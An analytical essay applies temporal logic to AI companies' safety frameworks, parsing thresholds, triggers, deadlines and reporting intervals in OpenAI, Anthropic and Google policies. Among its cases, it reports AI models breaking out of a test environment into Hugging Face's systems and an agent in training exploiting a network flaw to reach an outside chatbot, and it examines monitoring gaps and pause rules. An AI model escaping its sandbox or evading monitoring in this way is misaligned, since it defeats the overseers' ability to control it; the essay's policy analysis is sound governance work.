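In classical logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. A company whose models never cross a threshold therefore keeps the promise G (above → safeguarded) whatever it does about safeguards. This vacuous satisfaction isn't necessarily a defect. Karnofsky's compromise relies on it to win over people who doubt that models will ever gain the dangerous ability.

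An if-then commitment is defective when its trigger is so high that serious harm can come first. If a company promised safeguards only for a model that could shut down every power grid on Earth, it could release a model that could shut down one country's grid, without safeguards, and still keep its promise. If the duty stays the same, making the trigger harder to meet weakens the promise. Adding another condition to the trigger with "and" also weakens it, and is easier to overlook.

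*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2 of the framework, raised the concern that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws, while models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they can automate anything. It also said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". But less than sixteen months after publishing version 2, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That alone doesn't show that the threshold was low enough to bring safeguards in time.

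Triggers can also come true late. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement requires a model to produce a generational advance, comparable to the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The model must also keep up that pace for several months. A duty that depended on this test alone would not apply during those months, even though AI research would already be accelerating sharply. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Either is enough to meet the Critical threshold.

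### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient, for High capability. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it was.

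The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards that its framework attaches to High cyber capability. Such a failure could break the law, because California requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

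Let *internal* mean that the model is in large-scale internal use, and *guarded* that it has adequate misalignment safeguards. The two readings differ by one condition:

Midas Project: G ((high ∧ internal) → guarded)

OpenAI: G ((high ∧ autonomous ∧ internal) → guarded)

If the model was not autonomous, OpenAI kept the second promise vacuously. It would have struggled to show that it had kept the first. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use did not work in real time, and so could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

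The framework's table lists capabilities, risks and required safeguards in separate columns. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risks column, and the safeguards column contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. But the critique that described the Critical threshold as very high had already raised the question of whether the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and concluded that "it's not clear". That critique was unsympathetic to OpenAI's policy and predated the dispute, so the ambiguity was more than an after-the-fact excuse.

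Another passage supports the Midas Project. OpenAI lists claims that could show it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This makes a lack of autonomy a way of fulfilling the duty. The change shifts the burden of proof, even though (high ∧ autonomous) → guarded is logically equivalent to high → (guarded ∨ ¬autonomous). OpenAI has to make the case that the model lacks autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group has to assess that case, whereas if autonomy were part of the trigger, OpenAI would have no duty until someone found that the model was autonomous.

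The case would have been hard to make. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown the ability in those tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, while Irregular, an outside security company, reported that the model solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks.

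The two abilities also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating cyber operations from end to end, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had the first ability, so it is hard to see how the company could have been confident that the model lacked the second.

OpenAI had doubts about both capabilities, but it treated cyber capability as present because it could not rule it out, and autonomy as absent because the model had not demonstrated it. In May 2026 OpenAI described the first approach as its practice "out of an abundance of caution". If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required under either reading. This inconsistency is a better objection than the charge that OpenAI misread its own text.

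The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Instead, OpenAI used the system card on release day to explain what it had meant, and promised to make the point more explicit in future versions of the framework. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The same clauses after the Hugging Face breach

Five months later, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, several critics argued that the breach met the definition of Critical cyber capability and that OpenAI should therefore have halted development.

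Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but noted that the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the breach may not have included the most severe kind. This doubt affects only half of the definition, because a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Since "or" joins the two halves, OpenAI would have to argue that neither applies. It might dispute the second by arguing that the strategy was not novel or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

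The breach also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI could still dispute that it owed them, because the trigger requires "large-scale internal deployment" and these models were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.

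## "At time t", "ever" and "always"

OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model was that capable in August, but is no longer because OpenAI retrained it in September. The rule might cover only models that are currently that capable, or it might also cover models that once were. Capability thresholds raise the same doubt, because companies write about what happens when a model "reaches" a threshold but rarely about whether the model can later fall below it.

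### Three readings of "reaches the threshold"

The promise that a model which reaches the threshold will have safeguards while it is on public release can be read in three ways. On the *now* reading, a model counts as having reached the threshold in any month when it is above it. On the *ever* reading, it counts if it is above the threshold that month or was in any earlier month (`O above`). On the *from-then-on* reading, it counts only if it is above the threshold that month and in every later month (`G above`).

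"From some time on" could also refer to a starting point in the past, which would be O G above. This is true in the same months as G above, because a model that is above the threshold for good from month 3 is also above it for good from month 8. F G above would be a mistake, because if the model will cross the threshold for good in month 3, the formula is already true in month 1, and the duty would begin two months before the model crosses the threshold.

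In the invented history, the model has the ability from month 3 to month 10, is on public release from month 8, and has no safeguards from month 10.

| Reading | Months in which the model counts | Months in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Now: G ((above ∧ public) → safeguarded) | 3 to 10 | 10 |
| Ever: G ((O above ∧ public) → safeguarded) | 3 to 12 | 10, 11 and 12 |
| From then on: G ((G above ∧ public) → safeguarded) | None | None |

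The company's obligation ends in month 11 on the "now" reading and lasts as long as the model is public on the "ever" reading. On the "from then on" reading, the company had no obligation even in month 8, when the public could use a dangerous model, because the loss of the ability in month 11 shows that the model never had it permanently.

Anthropic's wording mostly favours the now reading. Two of its thresholds concern AI systems "with the ability" to help with weapons or "that can" replace scarce experts, and a system that has lost the ability no longer fits the description. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research needs the ever reading, since it concerns what a model "has been used" to do. Elsewhere Google writes of assessments indicating that a level "has been reached", which allows both readings. "The water has reached 90 degrees" suggests that it is still hot, but "she has reached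 the summit of Everest" stays true after she goes home. Google also treats the risk from a model as acceptable if its assessment indicates that no level "is reached". That present tense makes the now reading more plausible, because a retrained model could pass a new assessment.

Applying the from-then-on reading literally would require knowing the whole future. A drafter who wants to ignore a brief spike in ability can instead require a trial period or rely on a forecast. OpenAI requires a trial period, asking for several months of sustained self-improvement. Anthropic uses a forecast for research automation. Its test can be met if it will "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has said explicitly that it would not consider the threshold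 crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools.

### Abilities that disappear, and abilities that were there all along

Retraining produces a new set of weights but leaves the old set as dangerous as before. The entry for month 11 in the invented history is therefore correct for the copy that customers use and wrong for any old copy the company kept. Safeguards for customers can depend on the released copy, but protection against theft has to cover every dangerous copy until the company deletes it.

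There is also a case for applying the "ever" reading to the released copy, because retraining might only have suppressed the ability. A clever prompt or a little further training would then bring it back, and under the "now" reading a company might drop its safeguards as soon as the model failed a test for the ability. But the "ever" reading removes a reason to retrain, since the company's duty would continue anyway. A compromise would keep the duty in force until the company had made a strong argument that the ability was gone. Google's text doesn't provide for this. Google checks later versions of a model for new abilities and better performance, but not for lost abilities.

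The opposite case is an ability discovered after release. Suppose a researcher connects a year-old model to ordinary software and finds that it can now do something dangerous. Either the ability began with the new method, or the model had it all year and nobody knew. If the model had it all year, a company that released it without safeguards has been in breach all year. Choosing between "now" and "ever" doesn't settle which is true, because both depend on when *above* first became true, which depends on what "able to" means.

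Google's testing practice supports the second account for tools that Google can foresee. Google tries to test a model with enough added software and computing power to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". If likely future tools count today, their arrival later makes no difference. The text doesn't specify which account applies to a method that nobody could foresee, and it doesn't clearly require a new assessment when such a method appears. Google retests mainly when there is a new version, and a new way of using an old version doesn't count as one. But Google does monitor models after release, and it "may" update its assessment based on what it learns.

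Outside reviewers can also revise earlier judgements about whether a threshold had been crossed. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly "crossed their early warning threshold at the time". If they had, a duty triggered by being *above* the threshold was already in force in July, although nobody had yet concluded that it was.

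### Which model is "the model"?

Developers save many checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) during training and often release several versions of a model. Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". But it says "model" may also refer to a single checkpoint or version.

Suppose a company trains a checkpoint that is above the threshold, never releases it, and releases a weaker checkpoint from the same run. One reading asks whether any checkpoint c of the model has ever been above the threshold. The other asks whether the released checkpoint r is above it now:

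∃c O above(c)

above(r)

The symbol ∃c means "there is a c such that". Under the first reading, a harmless release would need safeguards. The second reading makes more sense for release decisions. It also fits Google's text better, because Google assesses particular checkpoints. Under this reading, the stronger checkpoint needs its own rules for security and internal use.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover both released and unreleased models as of a fixed "coverage date", which is close to a logician's "at time t". Each report must include every model publicly available on that date, and any model in internal use that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than models in earlier reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August identifies one system only as "Model 2". A checkpoint that crossed the risk threshold and then sat unused in storage would be out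 of scope. A model that staff started using after one coverage date and abandoned before the next would also be left out, except that Anthropic promises to review decisions of this kind in the next report.

Evidence about one checkpoint often has to be used to judge another. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. It had tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", but its conclusions appear in Anthropic's safety report under the released model's name. Applying them to the released model is reasonable only if that model differs little from the snapshot.

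One set of weights can also become two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. A formula with a single "model" in it can't describe this arrangement, because *above* applies to the weights while *safeguarded* and *public* apply to the product. Anthropic's policy can, because the protections Anthropic promises to maintain include access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its filters.

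Under Google's definition, a model made by fine-tuning an older one, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, usually isn't a new model, and this affects how much testing it gets. Google conducts a full capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, except for some low-risk releases. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The word "primarily" in the definition leaves some cases undecided, such as a model that had its own training run but learned mostly from an older model's answers.

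Google has a good rule for long chains of successors, which is to compare each version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment rather than with the version just before. Suppose a gain of ten points on some test counts as meaningful, and each version gains four. No version is meaningfully better than its predecessor, but the third is twelve points better than the last assessed checkpoint. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a similar worry about Anthropic's biological tests, in which each model does modestly better than the last. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably not past the next biological threshold, but doubts that the tests will give warning before a model crosses it.

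Anthropic's research-automation threshold can even be met before any model meets it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

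The two statements are compatible, but they matter for different promises. Anthropic's plans for this threshold apply once the threshold is met. They include its ambitious security projects and Risk Reports on their progress, subject to review by at least one outside expert. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's minimum duty to obtain a full external review applies when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold". Read literally, the November announcement triggers the first promise of a review but not the second. But a footnote describes the plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere that adds nothing to them, so it is unclear whether the announcement alone requires a review. The promise to delay while Anthropic has a clear lead is broader than the minimum duty, since it also covers a highly capable model that the company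 "will imminently develop". Outsiders can't easily tell whether that applies because, as Zinner points out, the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give a date for them.

### One safeguard always, or always some safeguard

"There will always be a safeguard" can mean that in every month some safeguard or other is working. It can also mean that one particular safeguard is working in every month. The formulas differ only in the order of two symbols:

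G ∃x working(x)

∃x G working(x)

A company that uses a filter until June and then replaces it with identity checks satisfies the first formula but may violate the second. If the company turns off its only safeguard on Monday and starts the next one on Tuesday, it violates both formulas, because neither allows a gap.

Anthropic's sentence "Specifics may change" favours the weaker formula, which is sensible because attackers learn the weaknesses of any filter that stays the same. The text is less clear about whether Anthropic could give up filters altogether. It lists filters among the protections that Anthropic will maintain or improve on, which suggests that there must always be a filter of some kind. But a reader could take "Specifics may change" to allow Anthropic to replace filters with a different kind of protection that works equally well.

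The same ambiguity can arise without any reference to time. Anthropic promises that certain Risk Reports will go to "at least one external reviewer". This could mean that one reviewer reads the whole report, or only that each section has a reviewer, possibly a different one. In version 3.4 Anthropic adopted the weaker reading. That lets specialists review what they know best, but there may be no outsider who has judged the whole argument.

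### "Current", "initial" and other words that point to a date

Ordinary temporal operators cannot refer back to the moment of speaking. Consider the sentence "One day the company will have retired every model that it now offers." The formula F ∀m (offered(m) → retired(m)), where ∀m means "for every m", does not capture it, because the formula is about the models on offer on that future day, and a model can't be on offer and retired at once. Hans Kamp solved the problem in "Formal Properties of 'Now'" (1971) with an operator, N, that returns to the moment of speaking. F ∀m (N offered(m) → retired(m)) means that on some future day, every model on offer today will be retired. Kamp proved that N can be eliminated from a logic without "every" and "some", but not from one that has them.

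"Current" usually works like N. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a safety goal of matching or exceeding "the current collective abilities" of the participants in its bug bounties at getting past its filters. On the natural reading, "current" refers to February, however long the work takes. Anthropic judged the goal complete after comparing its own system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. That comparison was harder than the goal required if the participants had improved since February, or easier if the best of them had left. The related plan in Anthropic's policy omits "current", so the natural comparison there is with whoever is taking part when Anthropic claims success.

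A drafter can keep a threshold's baseline from shifting over time by giving it a date. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model lets a team do work that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were updated each year, a model released in 2027 might add little to what 2026 models already offered, and perhaps no model would ever cross the threshold. Google avoids this by using a baseline without generative AI to measure how much models help attackers.

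Google's threshold for AI research is less secure because it refers to acceleration from "historical rates" without specifying when the history ends. If each fast year becomes part of the history, the next must be even faster to count as acceleration. Anthropic compares progress both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. Once AI contributes significantly, no new period can qualify for the second comparison, so that baseline stops rising. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Doubling the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

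The same facts can sound reassuring when they are compared with a moving baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's ability to speed up Anthropic's own research as "in line with current trends", which would still be true if the trend were accelerating.

### Fixed floors, ratchets and comparisons with rivals

N can refer back only to the moment of speaking. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger introduced a more flexible device, the freeze quantifier, in "A Really Temporal Logic" (1989). It is written "x." and gives the name x to the time at which it occurs, so that a later part of the formula can refer back to that time. They designed it for requirements with deadlines, but it can also distinguish three promises about the strength of a company's protections.

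Under a fixed floor, the protections never become weaker than they are on the day of the promise. Under a ratchet, they never become weaker than they have been on any earlier day since the promise. Under a comparison with a rival, they are always at least as strong as the rival's on the same day. Let strength(x) be the strength of the company's protections at time x, and rival(x) the strength of the rival's:

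Fixed floor: x. G y. (strength(y) ≥ strength(x))

Ratchet: G x. G y. (strength(y) ≥ strength(x))

Rival: G y. (strength(y) ≥ rival(y))

The floor and the ratchet differ only in the extra G at the front, which makes every new month a new floor. A promise never to be weaker than yesterday comes to the same thing as the ratchet, because a company that never slips from one day to the next can't slip over a year. With invented scores, and a promise made in month 1, the three give different verdicts:

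| Month | Company | Rival | Fixed floor | Ratchet | Rival comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Met | Met | Met |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Met | Too weak | Too weak |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Too weak | Too weak | Met |

In month 4 the company has its weakest protections yet, but it passes the comparison because the rival has weakened its own even more. The ratchet is the strictest promise about the company's own past, but it might discourage a company from trying an expensive extra protection for a month, because the company could never drop it afterwards.

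### Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections

Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it calls ASL-3 protections, could be a floor (never weaker than a fixed level) or a ratchet (never weaker than the strongest level reached so far). Its filters must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which is a floor set by the first version. The phrase "equally or more robust measures over time" could be a ratchet. The fixed floor is the better reading, because under a ratchet the reference to the initial filters would become pointless after the first improvement. But that floor covers only the filters. Anthropic doesn't specify a starting version for the other protections, such as access controls and bug bounties, and "our ASL-3 protections" could mean the original ones or those in place when it issued version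 3.4.

"As robust as" also hides a question about attackers. Suppose that the initial filters stopped 95% of attacks when they were new and would stop only 40% of today's, while the current filters stop 70% of today's. The current filters win a direct comparison today but fall short of what the initial ones achieved at launch. If robust(f, t) is the share of attacks from time t that filter f stops, with f₀ the initial filter at launch time x and f the filter in use at a later time y, the readings are:

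Same attackers: robust(f, y) ≥ robust(f₀, y)

Performance at launch: robust(f, y) ≥ robust(f₀, x)

Only the second reading obliges Anthropic to improve its filters as attackers improve. The text gives more support to the first, since Anthropic compares one filter with another and, in the same row of its policy, declines to make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers". However, that disclaimer concerns Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, so it doesn't settle what the promise means.

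Even a ratchet would only keep protections from getting weaker; it would not limit the danger that remains. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, although it describes the newer model as its most capable yet. Equal safeguards satisfy both a floor and a ratchet, but the risk still rises if a new model is more useful to an attacker who gets past them.

### Google's comparison with other models

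When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable for an external release, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of "other publicly available models". If another company's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release would probably add little risk. Unlike the formula above, this comparison doesn't commit Google to matching its rivals. It is one factor among several, and it can justify weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones.

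The text is best read as calling for a comparison on the date of the decision, because Google's governance body has to accept the risk before an external release. It doesn't specify what happens if the rival company later changes what it offers. Suppose Google releases a model with light safeguards in March, partly because a similar model with even lighter ones is already available. If the other company withdraws its model in June, one of Google's original reasons no longer holds, and Google's model may now be the easiest one to misuse. Google says that it "may" update its assessment after release, so a new comparison is allowed but not required.

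If two companies both reason this way, each can cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to keep its own weak, and both can be right that improving alone would achieve little. A fixed minimum standard for safeguards at either company would limit this effect. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that can all make strong safety arguments has the opposite effect, because better protection at those companies raises the standard Anthropic has to meet. Google also limits where its comparison applies. For models that could automate AI research, its list of what it may consider in judging safeguards omits other companies' models, but it allows those companies' security to influence how well it guards the model's weights.

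## Deadlines and reporting intervals

When a promise has no deadline, as with Anthropic's plan to share policy recommendations, there is never a day on which the company has broken it. In "Specifying Real-Time Properties with Metric Temporal Logic" (1990), the computer scientist Ron Koymans made deadlines part of temporal logic formulas. He was interested in systems that must react to their surroundings in time, where a late answer can be as bad as no answer.

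In metric temporal logic, an operator can have a time limit. If time is measured in days, F≤30 p means p holds now or at some moment in the next 30 days, and G≤30 p means p holds now and throughout the next 30 days. If 30 days pass without p, F≤30 p is false and nothing that happens later can make it true. Those 30 days are a bad prefix, so F≤30 p is a safety property, even though F p, which has no time limit, is a liveness property.

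In the invented history, the model crosses the threshold in month 3 and gets its safeguards in month 7. This satisfies the response requirement G (crossing → F safeguarded), and would still satisfy it if the safeguards had arrived ten years later. With a limit of three months, G (crossing → F≤3 safeguarded), the company is in breach when month 6 ends without safeguards. With a limit of four months, the company complies in the last month allowed.

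The change of class depends on an assumption about time. Alpern and Schneider's definitions don't include clocks, so they allow a history in which infinitely many moments all fall before day 30 and the deadline never arrives. Thomas Henzinger dealt with this in "Sooner Is Safer than Later" (1992) by defining safety relative to an assumption, in this case that time keeps advancing. This assumption is much easier to accept than the one behind an undated research promise, that the company will keep paying people to do the work.

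### A Risk Report every three to six months

Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Six months is clearly a limit, but three months could be either a minimum, which a company would violate by publishing a second report after ten weeks, or only the pace Anthropic expects. The second reading is better, because it is hard to see who would complain about an early report. On that reading, "at least every six months" would impose the same duty. A minimum would still have some justification, since Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than the safety reports it issues with new models, and thorough work takes time. Anthropic can also report urgent news in the analyses of individual models that it publishes between Risk Reports.

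The obvious formula for that duty, with *published* true only on the day a report comes out and limits in months, is a trap:

G (published → F≤6 published)

This is true of every possible history. F includes the present moment, so each report counts as its own successor. Starting the search on the following day repairs this, but the formula still has no force until there is a first report, and a company that never published one would satisfy it vacuously. A shorter formula solves both problems:

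G F≤6 published

At every moment, the next report must be at most six months away. The first report is therefore due within six months of the promise taking effect, and each later one within six months of the one before, give or take a day. Without the six-month limit, the formula would be the same as the one for OpenAI's promise of periodic review, which no finite record can show to have been broken.

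Anthropic's text doesn't specify what starts the first interval. This hardly mattered in practice because the initial Risk Report dates from February 2026, the month in which the policy introduced such reports. It would matter if each new version of the policy started a new interval, because Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart, and an interval that restarted each time would not have come close to six months. The sensible reading is that a revision doesn't restart the interval unless the company announces that it does.

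A further question is which dates to compare. Since version 3.4, a Risk Report's coverage date may be up to 30 days before its publication. Anthropic introduced the gap so that its staff would not have to work in very recent changes at short notice. A report may include later information, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that this information is complete. The six months could run from one publication to the next, from one coverage date to the next, or from the first report's coverage date to the second's publication. Two invented pairs of reports show the difference:

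| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Covers 1 January, published 31 January | Covers 1 January, published 1 January |
| Second report | Covers 20 July, published 20 July | Covers 20 June, published 20 July |
| Publication to publication | On time | 19 days late |
| Coverage to coverage | 19 days late | On time |
| Coverage to publication | 19 days late | 19 days late |

The promise uses the verb "publish", which favours counting from one publication to the next. On that reading, two reports can both be on time even if their coverage dates are almost seven months apart. Just before a new report comes out, the last complete public account can also be almost seven months old.

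"Every" can also refer to calendar periods instead of the gaps between reports. A company that must report once in each half-year could report on 1 January and 31 December, almost a year apart. Anthropic's range of three to six months seems to describe gaps, so the calendar reading is unlikely there. Google's promise to review its framework "at least once a year" could more easily be read that way. Reviews in January 2026 and December 2027 would then meet the promise, despite being 23 months apart.

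### When the company's finding starts the clock

When a model in internal use could pose unusually high risks, Anthropic's separate analysis of it is due "within 30 days of determining" this. With *finding* true only on the day of the determination, and limits in days:

G (finding → F≤30 analysed)

Suppose staff start using a risky model on day 0, and Anthropic determines on day 70 that it is risky and publishes the analysis on day 95. Anthropic would have kept this promise with five days to spare, although the public learned of the risk more than three months after staff started using the model. If the 30-day limit had run from the start of that use, the analysis would have been due by day 30.

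Starting the clock at a finding is justified because nobody can publish an analysis of a risk they haven't noticed, and a clock that starts with an unnoticed fact can run out before anyone could have acted. But the policy sets no deadline for reaching the finding, so a slow investigation can delay publication without breaching the policy. A drafter could set two limits, for example 45 days from first internal use to reach a finding and 30 more to publish. The public would then wait at most 75 days from first internal use. Temporal logic can't determine how long a company can safely go between evaluations.

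The formula has no release condition, so the analysis remains due even if the company stops using the model on day 80. The formula also gives no deadline for analysing publicly deployed models. The policy requires an analysis "when we publicly deploy" a model that Anthropic determines to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. "When" probably means on the day of deployment, but it could mean only that deployment triggers an analysis, which may follow later.

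"Within" can even look backwards. When a Risk Report needs full external review, Anthropic will share it with the reviewers "within one week of submitting" it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Sharing it three days before the submission seems to qualify as well as sharing it three days after. Metric temporal logic handles this by putting a limit on "once":

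G (submitted → (F≤7 shared ∨ O≤7 shared))

The looser reading probably suits Anthropic, which hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and the trust conduct theirs. Anthropic will also ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. The deadline is part of the request, so Anthropic keeps its promise by asking, even if a reviewer takes 60 days.

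### Three days late

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic disclosed a few cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements. In one, it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. According to Anthropic, the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. Anthropic called the definition of the interval "ambiguous". In the new version of the policy, it clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months.

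The ambiguity matters because an evaluation takes time. An interval might run from the end of one round to either the end or the start of the next. If a round lasts two weeks, a company that finishes three days late on the first reading may have started well over a week before the deadline, and so met it on the second. Anthropic took the stricter approach to its own unclear wording and reported the result as a shortfall.

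The formula F≤3 evaluated is false whether the evaluation comes three days late or never. A deadline alone therefore gives a company no reason to finish the evaluation once it has missed the date. A drafter can supply a reason by also including the same promise without a date, so that the work remains due, and by requiring the company to report how late it was. Anthropic did both without using a formula.

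Critics could fairly say that Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled the interval. Anthropic says the three-month interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is plausible, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But it is an argument for choosing the interval well, and it would have been equally good if the teams had finished on time. If Anthropic had promised only to evaluate "periodically", it would have had no overrun to disclose, and there might have been no public discussion of whether three months was right.

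The new rule had a second limit, measured in computing power. A full assessment was due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more hardware, or after six months of accumulated improvements to the model following its main training. A compute limit works like a deadline, except that a company can avoid reaching it by not scaling up.

### Minutes and seconds

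OpenAI's August 2026 rule, that staff should pause an activity unless they can clear a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes, sets the shortest deadline for a human decision in any of the companies' texts discussed so far. In minutes:

G (alert → F≤30 (cleared ∨ paused))

The rule is well designed because the activity stops if nobody reaches a conclusion, so staff don't have to prove that something is wrong. The formula is slightly stricter than OpenAI's text, which doesn't specify how soon after the 30 minutes the pause must come. The word "immediately" comes from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). SecurityWeek also used stricter wording, reporting that staff are "required to pause", while OpenAI wrote that they are "expected to".

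The 30 minutes also start only once an alert has been issued. OpenAI aims to issue that alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If both steps take the full time allowed, an hour passes between detection and the pause. The rule covers only the second half hour, and neither half includes the time before detection.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the times in a real case, citing a report by OpenAI. On 20 September an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped two and a half hours after that. These times alone don't show a breach of the 30-minute rule, which covers only highest-priority alerts that staff have not cleared.

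According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has also built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores the results of its permission checks, and OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. This would have made almost no difference in the September case, because nearly all the time passed before anyone gave the instruction. A 30-minute limit on the human decision would have saved about two hours. OpenAI now stops the work automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

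### Incident reports required by law

SB 53, the California law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The Code is voluntary, but all three companies have signed it, and companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The table gives the deadlines in SB 53 as signed in September 2025 and in the Code as published in July 2025.

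| Text | Incident | First report due | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
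| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

Under SB 53, the 15-day report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police. An Illinois bill sets a 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety failures, according to CPO Magazine.

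All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, as Anthropic's 30 days do, but "discover" and "become aware" leave it less control than "determine". A determination is a decision that a company can put off while it gathers evidence, whereas an engineer can discover something and email a colleague about it before any committee meets. It is still arguable whether one engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

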